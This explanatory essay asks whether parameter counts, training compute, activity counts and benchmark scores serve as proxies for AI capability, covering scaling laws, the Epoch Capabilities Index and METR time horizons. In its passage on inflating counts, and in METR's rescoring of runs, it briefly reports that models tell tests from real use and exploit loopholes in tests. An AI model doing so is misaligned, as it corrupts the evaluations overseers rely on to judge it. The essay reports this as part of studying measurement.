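# Counting parameters, models, papers and products as measures of AI progress

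## What a proxy for AI progress is and how to test one

A proxy for AI progress is something countable, such as the number of parameters in a model or the number of papers researchers publish in a year, that people use to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. They want to know about capability, meaning which tasks an AI system can do and how well, but capability has no agreed unit like the tonnes used for a crane's lifting capacity. To put a number on how well a model reasons, for example, a researcher has to pick some tasks, score the model on them, and then argue that the score reflects reasoning in general and not just skill at those tasks.

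Psychologists have the same problem with personality traits, and they call a proper match between a measurement and the trait behind it construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that AI testing needs the same discipline. The nearest thing AI has to a direct measurement is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks measure ability only indirectly, and cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to support its claim that evidence of construct validity is mostly missing. Its conclusion that many benchmarks are therefore "largely useless" seems too strong when the aim is only to rank models, since a model that beats another on most mathematics tests is probably better at mathematics. Scores are a poorer guide to how far apart two models are. A model that scores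 80% is not twice as able as one that scores 40%, and the last few points on a test may be harder to gain than all the others, or may come from questions with wrong answers in the key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

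Counting seems to avoid these problems. A parameter count is the same whoever does the counting, and anyone can get patent totals from a patent office. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that AI companies fund. Its *Issue Brief* on training compute concedes that safety rules would do better to refer to capability itself, but defends compute as a useful stand-in until better measures mature.

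### The basic quantities

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 16.2 billion words that became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

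"Frontier model" has two definitions in common use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database from a research organisation that tracks the field, gives the label to any model that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model by performance, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. Models chosen by the first definition use a lot of compute by construction, so a test of whether compute tracks capability has to choose its models some other way.

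Parameters, tokens and compute are tied together by simple arithmetic, at least for a dense model, which is one that uses every parameter for every token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four more. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) uses the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters and gets 3.14 × 10²³.

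The rule leaves out some of the computation, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the model's context. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, and its figures are 12% to 20% higher than the rule's. A difference of that size doesn't matter when comparing models that differ tenfold.

Two other complications are more serious. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of itself, so the formula should use only the active parameters, those that process a given token. Trinity Large, one of the open models to which *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule, has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would make the estimate 31 times too large.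 The same paper puts Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is over five times GPT-3's compute in a model less than a twentieth of its size, so parameter count and training compute can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

The other complication is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its good attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and then the ordinary training computation. By the same arithmetic, that is roughly 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter per token. A compute figure that covers only the first stage of training, on bulk text, leaves out these operations.

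### Inputs, activity and scores

People measure AI progress by counting inputs, activity or scores. Inputs are the parameters and training compute that developers use in the hope of producing capability. Activity is how much people in the field are doing, measured by the number of models, papers, patents, products and vendors. Scores are benchmark results, including the number of benchmarks on which models have reached the ceiling. Scores are the most closely related to capability, but every doubt about the benchmarks' construct validity applies to them too. Inputs are less closely related to capability but easier to define. Activity is the most visible to the public, and its connection with capability is the least obvious.

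One problem with using activity as a proxy is that much of it reflects diffusion, the spread of AI products and their use through the economy. When a developer lets other companies build on its model, a thousand of them may launch products within the year, which raises the vendor count by a thousand without improving the best model. Conversely, a large jump in capability may add only one to the number of models. Diffusion is still worth measuring for its own sake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion, and its conclusion notes that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on where and how people deploy the systems.

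### Four tests

A count is a trustworthy proxy for capability if it passes four tests. There should be a causal route between the thing counted and capability. The two should speed up and slow down together; it isn't enough for both to rise. Forecasts that people made from the count should have been correct. And it should be hard to raise the count without also raising capability.

These checks closely resemble the ones psychologists run on their instruments. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several, including whether a score predicts an outside criterion and whether it is uncorrelated with things unrelated to the trait.

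The best-documented causal link is from parameters, data and compute to a language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of about 0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Because they set the model sizes and held other things fixed, this is evidence of causation, not only association. However, the gain from adding parameters shrinks if the training data do not grow too. Loss is also not a direct measure of capability, because a slightly better prediction of the next token does not correspond to a fixed improvement in, say, repairing a program.

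*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single scale that Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks), goes straight to benchmark performance. Its model for systems that share a training recipe is

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The term b stands for the quality of the recipe, and it rises over time as methods improve. Compute has a causal route to capability, then, but capability can also go up while compute stays flat.

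The number of vendors has no comparable effect on capability. A hundredth company selling a chatbot built on someone else's model doesn't make the model any better. Better models may well attract more vendors, though. In that case the vendor count would change after capability does, so it could not serve as a leading indicator, which changes first.

### Why rising together proves little

People most often support a proxy by pointing to agreement in level, usually with a chart of two lines rising together. This is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a directory lists 10 AI products in year 0, and the best AI system that year can finish tasks that take a person 16 minutes.

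| Year | Products listed | Growth | Task length (minutes) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 16 | |
| 1 | 20 | ×2 | 24 | ×1.5 |
| 2 | 60 | ×3 | 36 | ×1.5 |
| 3 | 120 | ×2 | 72 | ×2 |
| 4 | 360 | ×3 | 144 | ×2 |
| 5 | 720 | ×2 | 216 | ×1.5 |
| 6 | 2,160 | ×3 | 324 | ×1.5 |
| 7 | 4,320 | ×2 | 648 | ×2 |
| 8 | 12,960 | ×3 | 1,296 | ×2 |

The correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Between products and task length it is 0.99, or 0.997 on logarithms, the natural scale for exponential growth. But the correlation between their yearly growth rates is exactly zero. In the four years when the directory doubled, task length grew by half in two and doubled in the other two. The same was true of the four years when the directory tripled. Knowing that listings tripled in a given year therefore doesn't help estimate that year's progress.

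*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) shows the same thing in real data. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England both fell, with a correlation of 0.95. By the standard significance test, the odds against this happening by chance were many millions to one. But that test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. In a series that drifts steadily downwards, each year's value is close to the previous year's, so 46 years of data contain far less information than 46 independent observations would.

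Yule imagined an enthusiast who would explain both declines by the progress of science. A common cause is easier to believe in for AI, because the same investment pays for product launches and training runs. But if investment linked the two closely, their growth rates would also tend to move together. Checking this often reveals a weaker relationship. SVDS's *Avoiding Common Mistakes with Time Series Analysis* finds that American oil imports from Venezuela and corn syrup consumption correlate at 0.88, while their yearly changes correlate at 0.24. KDnuggets' *Every time someone runs a correlation coefficient on two time series* (2018) gives a made-up pair of series that correlate at 0.96 although their daily changes are exact opposites.

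Comparing changes is a demanding test when the data are imprecise. Epoch AI marks an estimate of training compute as "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of three in either direction, so the ratio of two such estimates could be off by a factor of nine. The training compute of notable models has grown only about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. One year's change between two particular models is therefore mostly noise, and a fair comparison needs many models or a longer window. It should also allow for a lag, because a useful leading indicator would match next year's change in capability better than this year's. If both series grow at a steady rate, there are no changes of pace to compare, so the informative periods are those in which at least one of them speeds up or slows down.

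### Forecasts and inflation

Anyone who looks back over fifteen years of data can try dozens of counts, with dozens of lags, until one fits. A forecast made in advance prevents this, provided that it includes a number and a date. The forecast should also be compared with a simple extension of the past trend in capability. If the extension would have done as well, the proxy contributed nothing, even if the forecast was accurate. Scaling laws had a modest early success. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they expected larger language models to outperform existing ones. GPT-3, which followed in May, was more than a hundred times larger than the biggest model in their experiments. Its loss stayed close to the trend, and OpenAI reported fairly smooth gains on many other tasks, though not all.

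The last test is whether a count stays reliable once people care about it, since a measure tends to get worse when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Some counts are very easy to inflate. A developer can publish one model in five sizes and add five to the number of models, or advertise a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters without mentioning how many are active. Benchmark scores rise without any gain in capability when test questions leak into the training data, a problem known as data contamination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Training compute is more expensive to inflate because it takes real chips and electricity. However, outsiders often have to estimate it from limited evidence, such as leaks or a vague remark about months of training, and the entries that Epoch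 AI marks as "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of thirty.

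## The capability record that the counts are checked against

In the 2010s researchers mostly followed AI progress one test at a time. The best known was the ImageNet competition, held every year from 2010 to 2017, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures it got wrong on all five. The winner's error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, cut it to about 15%. By 2015 the winner's error rate was under 4%, lower than the roughly 5% of a person who had practised on the same kind of pictures.

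Language tests followed the same pattern, but faster. GLUE, a set of nine reading and grammar tasks, came out in 2018, and models passed its human baseline in just over a year. SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, came out in 2019, and models passed its human baseline at the start of 2021. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 answered 44% of them correctly. GPT-4 answered 86% correctly in March 2023.

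The gains are enormous, but they can't be added up, because eleven points of ImageNet error and forty points of MMLU have no common unit. Each benchmark also stops being informative once the best scores get close to the ceiling, so the record from 2010 to 2022 is a set of short, separate series. Two newer measures try to do better, one by linking benchmarks and the other by measuring capability in units of time instead of scores.

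### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins benchmarks by treating every score as evidence about two things at once: how able the model is and how hard the test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Then

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

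where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how sharply scores climb around that point. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a short stretch of capability.

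In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 55% and GPT-5 91%. On a harder one, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, they should score 6% and 33%. The same 1.05-unit difference in capability therefore produces a gap in raw scores of 36 points on the first test and 27 on the second.

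A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. That is enough because even when an old model and a new one share no useful benchmark, each shares some with the models in between.

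The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper sets the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150. Epoch also requires at least four benchmark results for a model, and it refits everything when new data arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed.

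Epoch AI converts ECI scores back into benchmark results to make the scores concrete. For example, one version of GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on practice problems in the style of an American mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

The paper checks how much information is lost by summarising a model in a single number. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves account for an average of 81% of the variation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This pattern suggests that developers specialise, and the index averages out those differences.

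### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the working time humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The procedure starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, which are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable timings. The AI system then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a loophole and rescore them. Finally METR fits a logistic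 curve, which can be written much like the one behind the ECI:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

Task length stands in for difficulty. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 (in natural logarithms) has a two-in-three chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can run by itself. Systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

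The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than threefold a year. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. The table lists later horizons beside ECI scores from Epoch's September 2026 data. The two Opus horizons come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR changed its task suite between the earlier horizons and these two, so small differences between them mean little.

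| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

When Epoch launched the index, five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. The steps from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 fit that rule reasonably well. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 do not, because they have the same ECI but the horizon of Opus 4.5 is more than twice as long. The two measures show the same general trend but can differ by a whole doubling for a particular model.

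By 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the time horizons of the newest models. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for the last quarter of the year, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. This was an expert judgement and can't be plotted as a point on a curve. METR based it mainly on information from Anthropic and on a single task, named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

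The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human timings, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were taken into account, and a systematic timing error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

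### The break in late 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the non-reasoning and reasoning models that set new ECI records within their own group. The line for non-reasoning models, based on ten record-setters between March 2023 and February 2025, rises by about 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, based on 13 record-setters from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14.

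There was also a jump when o1-mini came out. On that day, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6, a difference equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

This break makes late 2024 the most useful period in the record for testing proxies. A count that tracks capability should start to grow faster around then, or somewhat earlier if it is a leading indicator.

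Splitting a noisy series in two can produce different slopes even when the underlying trend hasn't changed, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests which curve would have best predicted the data. Epoch fitted eight curves of capability over time to each of four metrics. These are the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks; and a similar index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark.

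| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line with at most one bend, which the data choose | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises steadily |
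| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions fell from the later scores. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, through the end of the data. The main measure was the error over the next six months, a horizon Epoch had chosen in advance. Epoch also dropped observations to see whether the best-performing curve changed, and it prepared the data in four ways, partly so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

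The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four metrics, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the data support the claim that progress sped up much better than they support any particular growth rate. Hindsight also somewhat favored the reasoning split, because Epoch drew the dividing line after seeing that reasoning models were important. The strongest evidence for the break is that a single straight line did clearly worse on three metrics with quite different units.

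WeirdML showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted it best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code on that benchmark and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is very little for detecting a bend. Reasoning models arrived at the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at run time, so the cause of the break can't be determined from its date alone.

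### The record of November 2026

Epoch's September analysis extends the reasoning line to project an ECI of about 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. This projection can be checked against Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter, the Epoch Brief, reported that the model had scored a record 174.

The record landed at the top edge of the band, a level that about one new record in twenty should reach or exceed. It was six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule. This alone does not prove a second acceleration. The band describes the next record-setting model after June, and Fable 5.2 was not that model, since GPT-6 Astra had already reached 169. Releases also come unevenly, and at the start of September the best model in the data was nearly three points below the line.

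There is other evidence that the pace has picked up again. The record rose at about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and at about 22 from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5.2. Those endpoints make the later period look faster than it was, because GPT-5 Pro was a couple of points under the line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had access to internal information, found a similar speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

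### Limits of the yardstick

The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary, but Epoch claims that equal steps on it are, at least in theory, equally impressive. Every statement about acceleration depends on that claim. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that AI capability can be measured on any scale with equal steps, as temperature can in degrees Celsius.

Lewis is right that the equal steps come from the logistic curve. With a different S-shaped curve, the models would stay in the same order, but the distances between them would change, perhaps enough to bend a straight trend. The time horizon has the same weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore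 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through this easier range at around the time the trend seemed to steepen, so some of the speed-up in time horizons during 2024 may come from the tasks. The ECI and the mathematics index use no human timings and still show a break, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole speed-up as an artefact.

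A more practical problem, which Epoch warns about, is that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can therefore reward it. Progress on work without a checkable answer may have been slower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

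Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% time horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 times longer than the horizons OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a prediction of performance in a workplace. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the long horizons in the comparison are extrapolated from the ECI. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that its horizons reflect how long tasks take a newcomer with little background, and that other domains show similar exponential trends at very different levels. The rate of growth matters more than the level for judging a proxy, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did.

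Developers can also train models towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the models' scores. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more than other developers.

Finally, the index covers little before 2023. Epoch's September analysis leaves out earlier models, and even for small models from 2023 the estimates are imprecise. One chatbot from April 2023 has a score of 54 with an interval from 33 to 72. METR's series goes back to GPT-2, but with very short tasks. Any claim that a count followed capability in the 2010s therefore has to rely on ImageNet, the early language tests, or a model's loss, and none of these can show whether AI as a whole was speeding up.

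## Parameter counts and why they tracked capability until about 2022

Of the counts used to measure AI progress, the number of parameters has the best claim to have worked for a while. From 2018 to about 2022, ranking the leading language models by parameter count alone would have put them in roughly the right order of ability. This depended on how developers trained language models in those years, and it doesn't carry over well to other kinds of AI or to earlier decades.

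### Counting the parameters in a model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks many similar layers on top of each other. Their size follows from the number of layers and the width, which is how many numbers the network uses internally to represent each token. In the standard design, each layer has four attention matrices with width² entries apiece, and a second block whose two matrices have 4 × width² entries each. That gives

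parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its layers contain 173.9 billion parameters. It also has embedding tables, which convert each of 50,257 possible tokens and 2,048 positions in the text into a list of 12,288 numbers. The tables add 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion.

In a small model, the tables can hold more parameters than the rest of the network. Kaplan and colleagues trained some networks with two layers and a width of 128, which by the same arithmetic have about 0.4 million parameters in their layers and 6.6 million in their tables. They left the tables out because the parameter count then predicted performance much more cleanly.

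### The historical data

Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the first large collection of parameter counts in 2021, in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. It covers 139 systems, the earliest from 1952. They chose systems that were highly cited, had won awards or were historically important, and when a paper described several sizes they usually recorded the main one or the largest. They acknowledge several biases, including one towards models built to test how large a model could get. This last bias probably makes growth look faster than it was for ordinary models.

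Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, extended the collection to 238 models. The count is easy to recover even when a paper omits it, they note, because the architecture usually determines it. Training compute is much harder to reconstruct. Their growth figures are:

| Period and group | Models | Smallest to largest on the trend | Doubling time |
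|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 10 to 30 million | 39 months |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 30 million to 2 trillion | 4.2 months |
| 2018 to 2022, under 20 billion | 102 | 30 million to 20 billion | 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, over 70 billion | 27 | 70 billion to 2 trillion | No trend |

The paper reports that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from 1950 to 2018 and by another five in the next four years. Nobody disputes the acceleration, but the figures need some care. The table covers every kind of model, not only language models, and 80% of the data come from after 2010, so the early trend depends on a handful of systems. Epoch AI's web summary gives the second increase as four orders of magnitude, while the endpoints in the table give 4.8. The top of the range also includes early mixture-of-experts models, whose total parameter counts exaggerate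 their size.

Before 2018, parameter count was a poor guide to capability. AlexNet's result in 2012 was the biggest one-year improvement in the history of the ImageNet competition, but Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón found no jump in model sizes in any field in 2011 or 2012. They suggest that neural networks had been growing steadily and overtook other methods at that point. That may be right, but the rate of growth in model size still gave no sign of AlexNet's breakthrough.

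Parameter counts were a worse guide to capability when comparing systems from different fields. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet despite using almost 100,000 times as much training compute. Even within language, a large version of Word2Vec, a system that assigned a list of numbers to each word but couldn't write a sentence, had around 10 billion parameters in the early 2010s, more than six times as many as GPT-2.

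### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

From 2020 on, many language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number had more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. Villalobos and colleagues simulated steady growth with random scatter and estimated the odds of so wide a gap at about one in 100,000. The odds rose to one in 50 when they considered only language models, where the gap occurs.

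The researchers considered several explanations, including the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use for training. A single GPU of the time could hold only one or two billion parameters during training, and a machine with eight or sixteen of them could manage about 20 billion. Beyond that, engineers had to split the model across machines, which took a lot of work. Once a team had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 billion. However, the practitioners the researchers consulted did not mention this as a major factor. A similar limit applies when people use the finished model, since one GPU could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion.

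Competition is the best-supported explanation for the gap in model sizes. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model, so a team that wanted to beat it at generating text usually built something of similar size. Teams working on other problems, such as Arabic or Japanese text or better training methods, could use much smaller models. But Word2Vec was also ten times larger than its predecessors and no gap followed it, which weakens this explanation. Villalobos and colleagues were more confident in rejecting the idea that only rich companies could cross the gap, because the same companies also trained small models but almost none of intermediate size.

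If competition is the right explanation, developers chose sizes partly by looking at each other, and a parameter count reflects their ambitions as well as their technology. The last row of the table shows that models above the gap had no upward trend in size between 2020 and 2022. The average still rose because more teams were building very large models.

### The scaling law of 2020

The main reason to expect bigger language models to be better was the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in January 2020. For a model with *N* parameters, not counting embeddings, and as much training data as it can use,

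loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

The loss is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. The large constant depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning, but the exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as the model grows.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about the largest in the experiments, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which is the uncertainty of a guess among ten equally likely tokens (e^2.30 ≈ 10). The predicted loss falls to 1.93 at 15 billion parameters, equivalent to a guess among seven, and to 1.62 at 150 billion, or a guess among five. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same 16% (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84), so the improvement per added parameter shrinks quickly as models grow.

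The researchers then asked how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Larger models learned more from each token, so they recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it had finished learning from the data. Compared with training a smaller model almost to completion, this approach used 2.7 times as many parameters and reached the same loss with 65% less compute. The best model size rises as compute^0.73, so ten times the compute should be used to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. By the same rule, a model ten times larger needs about 23 times the compute and 2.3 times the data.

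The scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues implied that most of the money should go into parameters, and this advice prevailed until DeepMind's Chinchilla paper overturned it in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain why the law held, and they knew it had to fail somewhere, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their formulas for data and compute contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, a figure they thought could be off by a factor of ten.

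### Why size was enough for a while

A model's size can be used to measure its ability only if the other factors that affect ability stay constant or change along with size. For language models between 2018 and 2022, most of these factors did.

Developers had settled on the transformer, and within that design the arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. The choice of architecture mattered more. LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, matched transformers with the same number of parameters on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. A chart of performance against parameter count would therefore have been less orderly if it had mixed the two types.

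Data and compute were also closely tied to size. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, so ranking them by parameters also ranks them by compute. The link was looser across companies, but Villalobos and colleagues observe that after 2020 researchers who followed the scaling laws kept a nearly fixed ratio of data to model size. A parameter count therefore gave readers information about the whole training run, even if the developer had described little of it.

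Parameter counts were a poorer guide when models did not share that recipe. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 used about the same training compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, despite being nearly eight times the size. The same GPT-3 model beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on LAMBADA, a test in which models supply the last word of a passage, but it had seen some worked examples in its prompt and Turing-NLG had not. When GPT-3 models of different sizes were given the same prompts, scores on most tests rose fairly smoothly with size.

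### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT series is the example most people have in mind when they connect size with ability.

| Model | Released | Parameters | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | Handled language tasks well after extra training on examples of each one |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Answered 4% of Natural Questions correctly and scored 55 on CoQA, with no extra training |
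| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Answered 15% of Natural Questions and scored 82 on CoQA; with examples in the prompt, 30% and 85 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 1.8 trillion (estimate) | Passed the bar exam; answered 86% of MMLU questions, against 44% for GPT-3 |

Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, and CoQA tests conversation about a passage of text. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count. Press reports when it was released put the count at 1 trillion, and later estimates are usually about 1.8 trillion, in a mixture-of-experts design. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 did well on a range of standardized tests but still made up facts.

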